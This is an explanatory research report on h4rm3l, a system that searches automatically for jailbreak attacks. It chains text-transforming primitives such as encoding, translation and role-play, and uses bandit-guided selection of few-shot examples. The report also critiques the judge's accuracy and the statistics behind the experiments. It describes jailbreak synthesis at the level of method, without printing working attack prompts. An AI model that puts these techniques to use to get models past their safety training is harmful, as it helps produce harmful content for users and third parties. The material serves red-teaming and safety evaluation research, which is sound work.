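# How h4rm3l searches for jailbreak attacks: bandit-guided program synthesis and what its experiments show

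## What h4rm3l is and the terms needed to follow it

h4rm3l, short for "harm elicitation language", is a research system that searches automatically for jailbreak attacks. A jailbreak attack rewrites a prompt so that a language model answers a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Eight researchers at Stanford University built h4rm3l for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *h4rm3l*, describe three parts: a small programming language for writing attacks down, a synthesizer that generates new attacks in that language against one chosen model, and a toolkit that uses both to measure how well models hold up.

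### The trouble with fixed lists

Before h4rm3l, most safety tests of language models used a list of harmful requests and known attack prompts. A tester sent these to the model and counted how often it complied. In *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) objected that such a list is always out of date, because people keep finding new attacks, some of which modify or combine old ones. JailbreakBench, a large public catalogue from 2024, made testing easier to repeat, but its designers did not build its attacks to be combined.

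Interest in combining attacks goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model learns many skills from its huge pretraining text, such as reading encoded messages, but safety training covers only some of them. A request in an unusual form can then use a skill that safety training didn't cover. Attacks built on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests in the paper's tests, which included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

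Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by the same two failure modes, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

Mismatched generalization is the bigger problem for a fixed list of attacks. Training a model against every attack on the list deals with those forms, but it doesn't show that the model will resist a slightly different one. Two years after h4rm3l, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in benchmarks, whose attack sets are fixed at release while new attacks keep appearing. It cites a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024.

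### Attacks as functions, and how to score them

h4rm3l reaches the target model, the model under test, only through prompts and replies. This is black-box access. The tester needs neither the model's weights nor its internal states, so the same procedure works on a commercial model behind a paid interface and on one that anybody can download.

In h4rm3l, an attack is a function that takes the text of any request and returns a rewritten version. For example, a translation attack could turn "How do I renew a passport?" into the same question in Welsh. An attack prompt is the finished text of one request disguised in one way. Because an attack works on any request, a tester can try it on hundreds of them and measure how often it succeeds. Attacks can also be chained, because the output of one is valid input for the next.

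The rate is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a program p, the definition is:

ASR(p) = E[H(x, LM(p(x)))]

In the formula, x is a harmful request drawn at random from a pool, p(x) is that request after the program rewrites it, and LM(p(x)) is the target model's reply to the rewritten request. The judge H takes the original request and the reply, and returns 1 if the reply is harmful and on topic, and 0 otherwise. E, the expected value, averages these scores over the whole pool. If 20 out of 50 requests got harmful, on-topic replies, the estimated ASR would be 40%.

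Doumbouya and colleagues estimate this average. During the search, they score each program on five requests, which gives its synthesis score. They then retest selected programs on 50 requests.

The judge is GPT-4, instructed to sort replies under three labels taken from Wei and colleagues: a refusal, a harmful answer to the original request, or something unclear. Only the harmful answer counts as a success. H includes the original request, x, because the judge needs it to tell whether a reply is on topic, though the 2024 preprint left x out of the formula. Which prompt the judge sees can greatly change its verdicts. *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences, reports a case in which the judge from another benchmark, HarmBench, assessed the same stored replies twice, once alongside the original request and once alongside the rewritten prompt. Its verdicts shifted by 71 to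 87 percentage points. That result concerns one attack method and a different judge, so the size of the shift may differ for h4rm3l.

The requests come from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It began with 500 harmful strings for an attacker to make a model reproduce exactly, and 500 instructions asking for harmful help, on themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. h4rm3l uses the instructions, which had grown to 520 according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). Zou, Wang and colleagues noted that most safety-trained models decline such requests when asked directly. The h4rm3l baseline results support this. When Doumbouya and colleagues sent 50 of the requests unaltered, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 14% and each of the other five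 target models to 4% or fewer.

AdvBench contains many duplicate requests, which is partly why *Graph of Attacks* (2025) used a subset of 50. A random draw of five or 50 requests from the full set may therefore repeat topics. The choice of requests also affects the score. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) included only unambiguously harmful questions and found that attacks succeeded less often on them than on three existing benchmarks. AdvBench was not one of the three named, but the general lesson applies that an ASR can change with the program, the model, the judge or the set of requests.

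### The language and its two kinds of primitive

h4rm3l is a domain-specific language, meaning a small language for one sort of task, and it lives inside Python. Every h4rm3l program is a Python expression that chains primitives. A primitive is a single text transformation with settings that the program's writer fills in, such as which language to translate into. In outline, a program looks like this:

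`D1(θ1).then(D2(θ2)).then(D3(θ3))`

Each D is a primitive, and the corresponding θ contains its settings. D1 transforms the request, D2 transforms D1's output, and so on.

The order of primitives in a chain affects the result. If one primitive capitalises every letter and another appends a sentence, the appended sentence ends up in capitals only if it is added first. Twelve primitives would allow 1,728 different chains of length three, too many to explore comfortably by hand, even before varying the primitives' settings.

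Every primitive can use a random number generator with a fixed starting point, so other testers can reproduce transformations that involve chance. Each can also call an auxiliary language model for steps that ordinary code does badly, such as translation.

People wrote the specialized primitives to capture known attack families, such as encoding a request, translating it or wrapping it in role-play. h4rm3l also has two generic primitives. One adds text before the request, after it, or both. The other runs arbitrary code, and its main setting is the source code of a Python function that takes the request and returns a new text.

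The arbitrary-code primitive lets h4rm3l express any text transformation that a computer can carry out, because it accepts any Python function. A program with a single link that uses this primitive can therefore do anything the specialized primitives do. The text-adding primitive is technically redundant, but Doumbouya and colleagues included it because so many published attacks consist of added text.

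The h4rm3l paper concludes that the language can represent any jailbreak attack on a black-box model. I would not extend this claim to long conversations, because in the paper's formula a program returns one text and the judge scores one reply. An attack whose every message depends on the target's last answer fits that scheme poorly. Completeness also concerns only what someone can write in the language, so a search may still fail to find a given attack.

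Even if the generic primitives suffice, the specialized ones make programs shorter and easier for people to read. They may also help a language model write programs, since a primitive's name hints at its purpose. The text-adding primitive was named after role-play for this reason. The preprint presented the value of good names as a finding, but the conference version presented it as a hypothesis. The experiments tested the specialized primitives as a group, by running the search without them.

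Running arbitrary code is also risky, because a generated program can do anything on the tester's computer that Python can do. Doumbouya and colleagues saw no harm from this but advise running h4rm3l in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

### Program synthesis, few-shot examples and bandits

Program synthesis is the task of generating a program that meets a given criterion. In h4rm3l, a language model writes the programs, and the criterion is a high ASR against one target model. h4rm3l does not retrain the language model during the search. The model's prompt lists the available primitives and includes a few earlier programs to learn from, called few-shot examples. The list of primitives stays the same in every round, so h4rm3l steers the search by choosing which examples to show each time.

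That choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Choosing a café for lunch can pose the same problem. Suppose a diner has had a good meal on 14 of 20 visits to café A and on one of two visits to café B. Returning to A exploits what the diner already knows. But two visits are too few to judge B, which might be the better café, and the diner can find out only by exploring, which here means eating at B again.

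The Beta distribution can quantify this. It is a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1, which suits an unknown success rate. Two positive parameters, a and b, set its shape. The mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean the distribution narrows as a + b grows. The diner can start each café at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, then add 1 to a for each good meal and 1 to b for each bad one.

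| | Good meals | Bad meals | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 14 | 6 | Beta(15, 7) | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Café B | 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Each day the diner draws one random number from each distribution and eats wherever the number is higher. With these figures, the diner chooses B about one day in four despite its lower mean, because its distribution is so wide. More disappointing meals at B would narrow its distribution around a low value, so the diner would go there less often, while good meals would make B the usual choice.

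h4rm3l chooses few-shot examples from earlier programs. Two of its three selection rules do this by drawing from Beta distributions, and the third picks at random for comparison.

### Publication and the decision to release

Moussa Doumbouya is the first of the eight authors. The other seven, in alphabetical order, are Federico Bianchi, Davide Ghilardi, Anna Goldie, Dan Jurafsky, Christopher Manning, Ananjan Nandi and Gabriel Poesia. They posted the preprint in August 2024, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted it for 2025. The final version dates from March 2025. The subtitle changed from "A Dynamic Benchmark of Composable Jailbreak Attacks for LLM Safety Assessment" to "A Language for Composable Jailbreak Attack Synthesis", which moves the emphasis from the test set to the method of generating it.

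Doumbouya and colleagues also changed their release plan between the preprint and the final version. In the preprint, they acknowledged that h4rm3l could help attackers as well as developers, so they planned to publish the benchmark and the code for repeating their experiments but share the synthesizer only on reasonable request. This plan was hard to reconcile with the preprint's list of contributions, which included open-source software for synthesizing attacks. The final version drops the restriction and still includes the open-source software.

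The h4rm3l release includes the toolkit with its synthesizer, 15,891 attacks, and 33,900 model replies with the judge's verdicts, according to *Datasheet*, an undated document by Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues that accompanies the software. All of it carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Version 0.2.4 is available under the same licence from the *h4rm3l* listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The listing does not specify whether that package includes the synthesizer, but the authors' project page, *h4rm3l*, describes synthesis tools as part of the toolkit.

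In their ethics statement, Doumbouya and colleagues say their purpose is solely defensive. They want developers to learn of weaknesses in time to fix them, and they offer the attacks for building and testing safety filters. They discourage malicious use and commit to updating the usage guidelines. They also warn that filters built on these attacks might refuse legitimate requests. They do not explain in the statement why they dropped the earlier restriction. It would probably have given little protection, since the search procedure and its main settings were already in the preprint.

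Wei and colleagues handled the same problem more cautiously in 2023. They reported preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and left the exact prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. Withholding prompts protects a model until its developers have trained against them. Releasing a synthesizer has a more lasting effect than releasing prompts, because anyone can run it again on the patched model.

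## How the synthesizer searches, step by step

The synthesizer runs a loop (Algorithm 1 in Doumbouya et al.) that maintains a pool of programs it can use as few-shot examples. The pool starts with 22 attacks, 17 from published work and five the team wrote by hand, and grows as the search finds better ones.

### One iteration

Each pass through the loop is an iteration, with six steps:

1. Draw 15 examples from the pool, using one of three selection rules.
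2. Show them to the writing model and ask for 20 new programs.
3. Discard any program that is invalid.
4. Test each remaining program on five AdvBench requests to get its synthesis score.
5. Add to the pool every new program that scores above the pool's mean.
6. Copy the scores of all the valid new programs into the record of each of the 15 examples.

The limit is 15 examples because that is how many fit in the writing model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompt presents them as the best programs found so far and includes instructions to write variations and new combinations, but no exact copies.

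Algorithm 1 does not define "invalid", but the compiler in the paper's appendix rejects any expression that Python cannot evaluate. A program can pass such a check and still contain custom code that crashes while rewriting a request. The arbitrary-code primitive then returns an empty string, so the target model receives a blank prompt, or only the text that other primitives add, and the program will probably score 0.

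Every program gets its own random draw of five requests, so two programs from the same iteration usually get different ones. With five requests, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

Each program added in step 5 scores above the current mean, so each addition raises the mean that later programs must beat. Algorithm 1 takes the starting examples' scores as given. When Doumbouya and colleagues later retested those 22 attacks on GPT-4o, the average ASR was about 13%. If the starting scores were similar, a new program at first needed only one success in five to be added. Once the mean reaches 0.4, a program needs three, and from 0.8 upwards it needs all five.

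The synthesizer never removes a program from the pool or tests it again. A weak starting example stays available throughout the search, and a program that joined the pool through a lucky score keeps that score. When the search ends, the synthesizer returns every valid program it generated, including those that never joined the pool.

### What a search costs

Each iteration tests twenty programs on five requests each, so the target model receives up to 100 queries and the judge assesses up to 100 replies. The writing model also generates one long reply, and some programs call an auxiliary model.

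The search against GPT-4o ran for 100 iterations and took 33.6 hours. It produced 1,939 valid programs out of a possible 2,000, which comes to 9,695 target queries and as many judgements. Doumbouya and colleagues report six searches, one for each target model. These produced 10,460 programs in total, or about 52,300 target queries.

Those searches varied in length. Three of them, against the two Llama models and Claude 3 Sonnet, stopped after 75 to 96 iterations. All three ended in the same minute, so somebody probably halted them together.

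Doumbouya and colleagues used only five requests per program to save time, accepting less reliable scores. Fifty requests per program would have meant up to 1,000 queries to the target model in each iteration. If the running time had risen in proportion, the GPT-4o search would have taken two weeks.

### Three rules for choosing examples

h4rm3l uses a bandit only in step 1, to choose which examples to show the writing model. The reward for these choices is indirect, because it comes from the programs that the model writes after seeing the examples. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a bandit to choose among known jailbreak attacks.

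Each selection rule gives every program in the pool a random weight, and programs with higher weights are more likely to be among the 15.

| Rule | Distribution of the weight | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Chance alone |
| ASR Rewarded | Beta(λts, λt(1 − s)) | The example's own synthesis score s and the iteration number t |
| Offspring ASR Rewarded | Beta(1 + Σsᵢ, 1 + Σ(1 − sᵢ)) | The scores sᵢ of programs written when the example was on show |

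Random draws fresh weights in every iteration, so no example has a lasting advantage over another.

### ASR Rewarded: certainty that grows with the clock

ASR Rewarded rests on the assumption that successful programs make good examples. The mean of an example's distribution is its score, s, and the variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1). The variance shrinks as the iteration number, t, grows, so weights scatter widely in early iterations and settle close to the score later. Doumbouya and colleagues intended this to produce exploration first and exploitation later. The constant λ, which the tester sets before the search, controls how quickly the distributions narrow.

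The table below follows an example that scored 0.8, or four successes in five requests. It uses λ = 1 for illustration because the paper does not give the experimental value. The last row shows the result that the five requests alone would justify, found by adding four successes and one failure to Beta(1, 1), as in the café example.

| | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
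| Iteration 1 | Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Iteration 10 | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Iteration 50 | Beta(40, 10) | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Its own five trials | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Nothing in the first three rows depends on how much the example has been tested. A program that joined the pool in iteration 49 has been tested on five requests, but in iteration 50 its distribution is Beta(40, 10), which would suit a program with about 40 successes in 50 trials. An example from the first iteration with the same score gets the same distribution. The distribution narrows as the iteration count rises, whereas in a standard bandit it narrows as evidence about each option accumulates.

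How much this matters depends partly on λ, since only the product λt enters the formula. With λ = 0.1, the distribution at iteration 50 would be Beta(4, 1), which is about as wide as five trials warrant. With λ = 1, it would already be that narrow at iteration 5. Without knowing λ, a reader cannot work out how overconfident the actual searches were.

The formula also fails when a score is 0 or 1. A Beta distribution needs two positive parameters, but a score of 0 makes the first parameter zero and a score of 1 makes the second zero. Such scores are not rare. Seven of the 22 starting examples drew no harmful reply from GPT-4o in 50 retest requests, so they would almost certainly have scored 0 on five requests. Some programs scored 1 during the searches against the Claude models, succeeding on every request.

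Neither the paper nor its project page gives a rule for these cases, but the code must handle them somehow, since the searches ran. It could simply assign a constant weight of 0 or 1, but that would permanently exclude failed examples and give a program with five lucky successes the top weight in every later iteration. Adding 1 to both parameters would reduce both effects.

### Offspring ASR Rewarded: credit for the whole group

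A strong attack program can still be of little use to the writing model as an example, for instance if the pool already holds several near-copies. Offspring ASR Rewarded therefore uses the scores of an example's offspring instead of the example's own score. The offspring are the valid programs that the model wrote when the example was among the 15.

A new example starts at Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Each score counts as a fraction of a success, so a program that scores 0.4 adds 0.4 to the first parameter and 0.6 to the second. Suppose the search shows the example once and gets 20 valid programs with an average score of 0.4. This adds 8 to the first parameter and 12 to the second, so the distribution becomes Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

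Under this rule, unlike ASR Rewarded, an example's distribution narrows only when the search shows that example. The formula also works for every possible score because both parameters start at 1.

Its weakness is credit assignment, because all 15 examples shown to the writing model receive the same 20 scores. If one example inspired every good program and the other 14 contributed nothing, all 15 records would still change by the same amount. The prompt's instruction to use ideas from all the examples equally makes the problem worse.

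Repetition could in principle separate the useful examples from the rest, because the groups change each iteration and a helpful example should appear more often in the good ones. But 100 iterations provide only 1,500 places, so if the pool grew to 300 programs, each would appear about five times on average, always with 14 others. That is little evidence, yet a single appearance cuts the standard deviation by almost two-thirds, because the 20 scores from one prompt count as 20 separate trials of the example.

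An example's record also depends on when it was shown. Offspring scores tend to rise during a search as the pool improves, so an example shown early gets lower scores than an equally useful one shown late, and the rule never discounts old results. New examples start with a mean of 0.5, which favours them while typical offspring score 0.4 but counts against them once typical offspring score 0.7.

This rule has no parameter like λ. Doumbouya and colleagues suggest adding one in future work, which would let a tester control how quickly the search narrows.

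### Weights in place of the highest draw

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, draws a random number from a Beta distribution for each option and takes the option with the highest draw, as the diner did. Algorithm 1 makes the same draws but passes them to a sampling step as probabilities, so the option with the highest draw is the most likely to be selected, but not certain.

In the café example, the diner took the higher draw and went to café B about one day in four. If the diner used the same draws as weights, that would rise to about two days in five. The gap would widen with experience. If long records confirmed success rates of 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B, a diner who took the higher draw would almost stop visiting B, while one who used weights would still go there on 42% of days, because 0.50 is 42% of the sum of the two rates.

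For ASR Rewarded, this greatly reduces the influence of λ and t, because a program's average weight equals its score in every iteration, however wide its distribution is. In a pool of 200 programs, half scoring 0.8 and half scoring 0.4, about ten of the 15 places would go to the stronger half in both iteration 1 and iteration 50. Random would split the places evenly. If the search instead took the 15 highest draws at iteration 50, with λ = 1, nearly every place would go to the stronger half.

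As printed, ASR Rewarded steadily but fairly mildly favors programs with higher scores. This makes its overconfidence about new programs less harmful. It also means that λ probably affects the balance between exploring and exploiting less than Doumbouya and colleagues suggest. They write that a lower λ gives more diverse attacks with a lower average success rate, but report no experiment that varies λ.

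Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, use full Thompson sampling for a similar problem. Their method, REx, asks a language model to repair a faulty program, which yields a new program that may itself need repair. As in h4rm3l, the options multiply during the search. REx gives each program this distribution:

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N)

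Here h is the share of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C is a constant that sets how much h counts. REx draws one value from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest value. With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts at Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. After ten failed repairs, its distribution is Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. REx then tends to choose programs with fewer failed repairs.

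REx avoids several of the difficulties in h4rm3l. The added 1s keep the distribution defined when a program passes all or none of its tests. N counts only the attempts on that particular program, so a long search doesn't make a new program's distribution narrower. REx also repairs one program at a time, so each result can be attributed to a single program.

Tang and colleagues tested REx on programming contests, visual puzzles and software verification. It typically cut model calls by a factor of 1.5 to 5 compared with simpler strategies, though it gained little on easy problems. They did not test a version that used the draws as weights, so we can't tell from their results how much h4rm3l would gain from switching.

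REx can stop at the first correct program, while a red-teaming search like h4rm3l's should find many different attacks. Always taking the 15 highest draws could fill the prompt with close variants of one successful program. Weighted sampling keeps the prompt more varied, but it shows weaker examples more often.

### What the random variant still learns

The search still learns under the Random rule, because only step 1 is random. Under all three rules, new programs join the pool only if they beat its mean, so after a few dozen iterations a uniform draw mostly picks programs that have already done well. The writing model builds on those, and the best of its new programs join the pool. This resembles an evolutionary algorithm that selects which candidates survive, even if the survivors breed at random.

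Comparing Random with the other two rules therefore measures only what non-random selection adds to this filter. The benefit may well be small late in a search, when most programs in the pool have similar scores. If the scores range from 0.6 to 1, the best program's average weight under ASR Rewarded is less than twice the worst program's.

Testing whether the search learns at all would require a different baseline, such as one that draws every prompt's examples from a fixed pool of the original 22 attacks. Doumbouya and colleagues did not run one. Their fourth variant keeps the growing pool and ASR Rewarded selection but removes the specialized primitives, so it tests the language rather than the search.

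## Which synthesizer variant did better, and how sure the scores are

Every score in h4rm3l is a count of verdicts from one judge, GPT-4, so a comparison of synthesizer variants depends first on how accurate those verdicts are.

### How well the judge agrees with people

The prompt for the judge, GPT-4, contains the original request, the attack program, the rewritten request and the reply. GPT-4 needs the program and the rewritten request because a target model that receives an encoded request may answer in the same code. When GPT-4 labels a reply harmful, it must also return the decoded harmful content and explain why the other two labels don't fit.

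ASR in h4rm3l measures compliance more than danger, because a reply counts as harmful if it shows any sign of willingness to comply, even if nothing in it would work. In one borderline case, the target model agreed to write a malicious program but produced no code, and the annotators still counted the reply as harmful.

Doumbouya and colleagues checked the judge against human labels for each of the paper's two versions. Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with. Recall is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags.

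| | Judge, first version | Judge, final version | Human annotators, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 93, all from Claude 3 Haiku | 122, from six models | The same 122 |
| Precision | 88% | 72% | 91% |
| Recall | 100% | 76% | 87% |

The first check was the easier one. Two of the authors labelled 100 replies and dropped the seven they disagreed on, which were probably among the hardest. Only 22 of the remaining 93 were harmful, so the perfect recall is based on just those 22. Doumbouya and colleagues had also used some of the replies they had labelled to refine the judge's prompt.

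For the final version, seven people produced 576 labels, and the most common label for each reply was treated as correct. The paper concludes that the judge is "strongly aligned with human judgment". That seems too strong, since more than a quarter of the judge's "harmful" verdicts were wrong. The human scores are probably slightly too high, because each annotator's own label helped decide the correct answer. When a reply had only one annotator, that person's label was automatically counted as correct.

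### What judge errors do to an ASR

A false alarm raises the measured ASR and a missed harmful reply lowers it, but the two rarely cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the expected result:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true ASR. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the same thing as recall. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless replies that the judge calls harmful. If about a third of the 122 validation replies were harmful, which is plausible because the sampling gave equal weight to the three labels, the reported precision and recall imply an FPR of about 15%. The formula then gives:

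| True ASR | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected measured ASR | 15% | 27% | 45% | 64% | 76% |

The judge's error rates must vary with the program. If these rates held for every program, the judge would make weak attacks look stronger and strong attacks look weaker, and scores would have a ceiling of 76%. But the best program in the GPT-4o retest scored 94%. The judge also labeled none of GPT-4o's replies to 50 unaltered requests "harmful", where an FPR of 15% would have produced seven or eight such verdicts. The rates probably vary because plain refusals are easier to judge correctly than strange replies to disguised requests.

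Such variation can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. The same can happen with two attacks on one system. h4rm3l's variants all target GPT-4o, which removes differences between target models, but their programs may still draw different kinds of reply.

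The style of a reply alone can change an automated judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite stored replies as bullet points, news or stories, which made almost no difference to human judgments. The story style made several automated judges more likely to mark unsafe replies as safe, while bullet points slightly improved their accuracy. Many h4rm3l programs ask for a particular style or role, so this result probably matters for h4rm3l's scores, although GPT-4 with h4rm3l's long prompt may be less affected by style than the judges in that study.

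A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found worse problems. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under several attacks and compared them with the verdicts of four specialized judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was deliberately hard because it included only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. The judges would have scored better on ordinary replies, which include many plain refusals, but the flagged replies are the ones that determine an ASR.

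The audit also describes how a search can unintentionally exploit its judge, by feeding the judge's verdicts back into the search or by trying so many candidates that some succeed through false alarms. h4rm3l does both. A program that tends to trigger false alarms gets a high synthesis score, enters the pool and becomes an example for the writing model. Retesting on new requests doesn't remove this error, because the same judge scores the retest.

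*A Coin Flip for Safety* partly corrects the scores by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision. With h4rm3l's judge precision of 72%, a measured ASR of 80% would become 58%. This is only a rough estimate, because the correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and precision is usually higher for attacks with a high true success rate. Hand-labelling a sample of replies from each variant would be more reliable.

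### Picking the best of many noisy scores

The scores would be noisy even with a perfect judge, because each program is scored on only five requests. A program with a true ASR of 50% has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding on all five. Among 1,800 such programs, roughly the number one search produces, about 56 would do so by luck. Ranking by synthesis score puts these programs at the top, so the top scores overstate the programs' true ASR.

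Doumbouya and colleagues track each search by the mean synthesis score of the 20 best programs found so far, a measure that is very susceptible to this effect. If all 200 programs from the first ten iterations had a true ASR of exactly 40%, the top 20 would be expected to average about 79%. After 1,800 programs with the same true ASR, that average would be about 98%. The measure also can't fall, because a program leaves the top 20 only when a higher-scoring one replaces it. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a search is learning.

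In the search against Llama-3-8B, the top-20 score passed 80% after more than 60 iterations. But when the ten highest-scoring programs were retested on the same model, they averaged 54%, with results from 34% to 74%.

The noise also weakens one of the paper's arguments about diversity. Doumbouya and colleagues plotted the programs that scored over 40%, placing those with similar source code close together. They found neighbours with very different scores and concluded that small changes to an attack can greatly alter its success. That may be true, but each program was scored on only five requests, so scores above 40% can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. The largest possible gap is two requests, which chance alone can easily produce.

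The retest is much more trustworthy because it uses 50 requests, and averaging all ten selected programs avoids selecting for lucky scores again. A single program's score is still imprecise. If a program succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Reporting only the best of the ten would reintroduce selection bias, though less than before.

The retest also avoids a common way of inflating an ASR, which is to count a request as a success if any of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack that samples 392 replies per request. With that many attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. h4rm3l appears to have taken one reply per request, since its release contains 33,900 replies, which is 113 programs times 50 requests times six models. Its figures are therefore not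 comparable with best-of-many results from other papers.

### The three selection rules on GPT-4o

Doumbouya and colleagues ran all four variants against GPT-4o. Three used the full set of primitives, each with a different selection rule, and the fourth used ASR Rewarded with only the generic primitives. ASR Rewarded with the full set had the highest top-20 synthesis score, passing 80% by iteration 10, so they used it for the other five target models. The generic-only search was still below 70% after 80 iterations.

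They then retested ten top programs from each variant. The paper lists the 40 results individually, without averages or a significance test. The means and statistical comparisons below were calculated for this report from the preprint's list.

| Variant | Mean ASR on GPT-4o | Range | Iterations that produced the ten programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR Rewarded | 80.4% | 68–92% | 22–91 |
| Offspring ASR Rewarded | 71.2% | 46–84% | 0–41 |
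| Random | 70.4% | 44–94% | 26–90 |
| ASR Rewarded, generic primitives only | 25.6% | 16–42% | 7–77 |

ASR Rewarded has the highest mean, and none of its ten programs is very weak. The Random search found the best single program, at 94%, but the best ASR Rewarded program reached 92%, a difference of one request in 50.

The 10-point lead over Random is suggestive at most. A Welch test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the two rules were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 1.5 points behind to 21.5 points ahead.

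Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it wrongly treats the ten programs from a search as independent. Three of the ten Random programs came from the same iteration, so the writing model produced them after reading the same 15 examples. A lucky early program can also enter the pool and influence everything that follows. Doumbouya and colleagues do not report repeating any search, so the comparison has in effect one observation per rule and cannot show how much two searches with the same rule would differ.

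The Offspring result is even harder to interpret. The paper reports that both bandit rules outperform Random, but Offspring led by less than one point on the retest. The rule's shared-credit problem could explain this, or the search may have ended early, since none of its ten programs dates from after iteration 41. The paper doesn't give the length of this search, but an indirect estimate suggests that it ran past that point. The release contains 15,891 programs, of which the six main searches account for 10,460. If the other 5,431 came from the three remaining GPT-4o searches, and none exceeded 100 iterations of 20 programs, the Offspring search must have lasted at least 72 iterations. In that case, either its later programs scored no better or the authors eliminated them when breaking ties.

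The search produced one of the Offspring programs in its first iteration, when the pool held only the starting attacks. That program scored 82% on the retest, slightly above the ASR Rewarded mean, so the writing model and the starting examples could produce a strong attack on GPT-4o before the bandit had learned anything. One program doesn't show that the search was unnecessary, but it makes the missing baseline, a fixed pool of starting examples, more important.

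A fair comparison would run each rule several times for the same number of iterations, retest the top programs, and treat each search as one observation. Running five searches for each of the three rules, one after another, would take about three weeks at the speed of the original GPT-4o search. Until someone does this, ASR Rewarded is a reasonable default, but its advantage over random selection is unproven.

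### What the specialized primitives contribute

Removing the specialized primitives lowered scores far more than any change of selection rule did. With the same selection rule, the mean retest ASR fell from 80.4% to 25.6%. The best program built from generic primitives alone scored 42%, below the 44% scored by the weakest of the 30 programs from the other three searches. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only one search used the generic primitives alone.

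Most of this gap doesn't appear in the synthesis scores because selecting the top scorers inflates the scores of weak programs more than those of strong ones. If 1,600 programs all had a true ASR of 20% and were scored on five requests each, the top 20 scores would average about 71%. A published curve that stays just under 70% is therefore compatible with the poor retest result.

Doumbouya and colleagues conclude that human-designed abstractions are valuable for finding attacks, and the evidence supports this for their system. Removing the abstractions did not reduce what the language could express, so the search did worse because good programs were harder to write.

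Invalid programs don't seem to explain the failure. The identifiers in the retest list number the valid programs in order, and the generic-only search had reached number 1,550 by iteration 77, close to the maximum of 20 valid programs per iteration. So nearly all its programs passed the validity check, though some may still have crashed when run.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the abstraction helped, because it changed several things at once. A specialized primitive has a suggestive name, a one-line description, and text or code that people have already written and often tested. The model writing the programs can call all of that with a few words. Without these primitives, the model had to write or copy the full code for each step, and its few-shot examples were longer and harder to read.

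The authors' untested guess that good names help is one of these possible explanations. The generic-only search kept the role-play name and still did badly, so a good name is not enough by itself, though it may help. A direct test would keep every primitive's code and description but replace the names with neutral labels, and a second test could remove the descriptions as well.

The value of the abstractions probably also depends on the model that writes the programs. A model that programs better needs less ready-made code, and language models have become much better at programming since these searches ran in mid-2024, so the 55-point gap may not hold for a current model.

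### Longer chains scored higher

Across all 10,460 programs from the six main searches, those with more primitives generally had higher synthesis scores. Doumbouya and colleagues take this as support for Wei and colleagues' idea that combined attacks can succeed where single ones fail. The noise from scoring each program on five requests matters less here, because it mostly averages out over large groups of programs not selected for their scores.

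The result is still only a correlation. The writing model chose the length of each chain while imitating programs that had already done well. If programs became both longer and better as a search went on, length and success would rise together even if the extra primitives did nothing. Pooling six target models could create a similar pattern if searches against easier targets happened to favour longer chains. Longer chains are also more likely to include one effective primitive, which might work just as well alone. And they may draw stranger replies, which the judge could misclassify more often.

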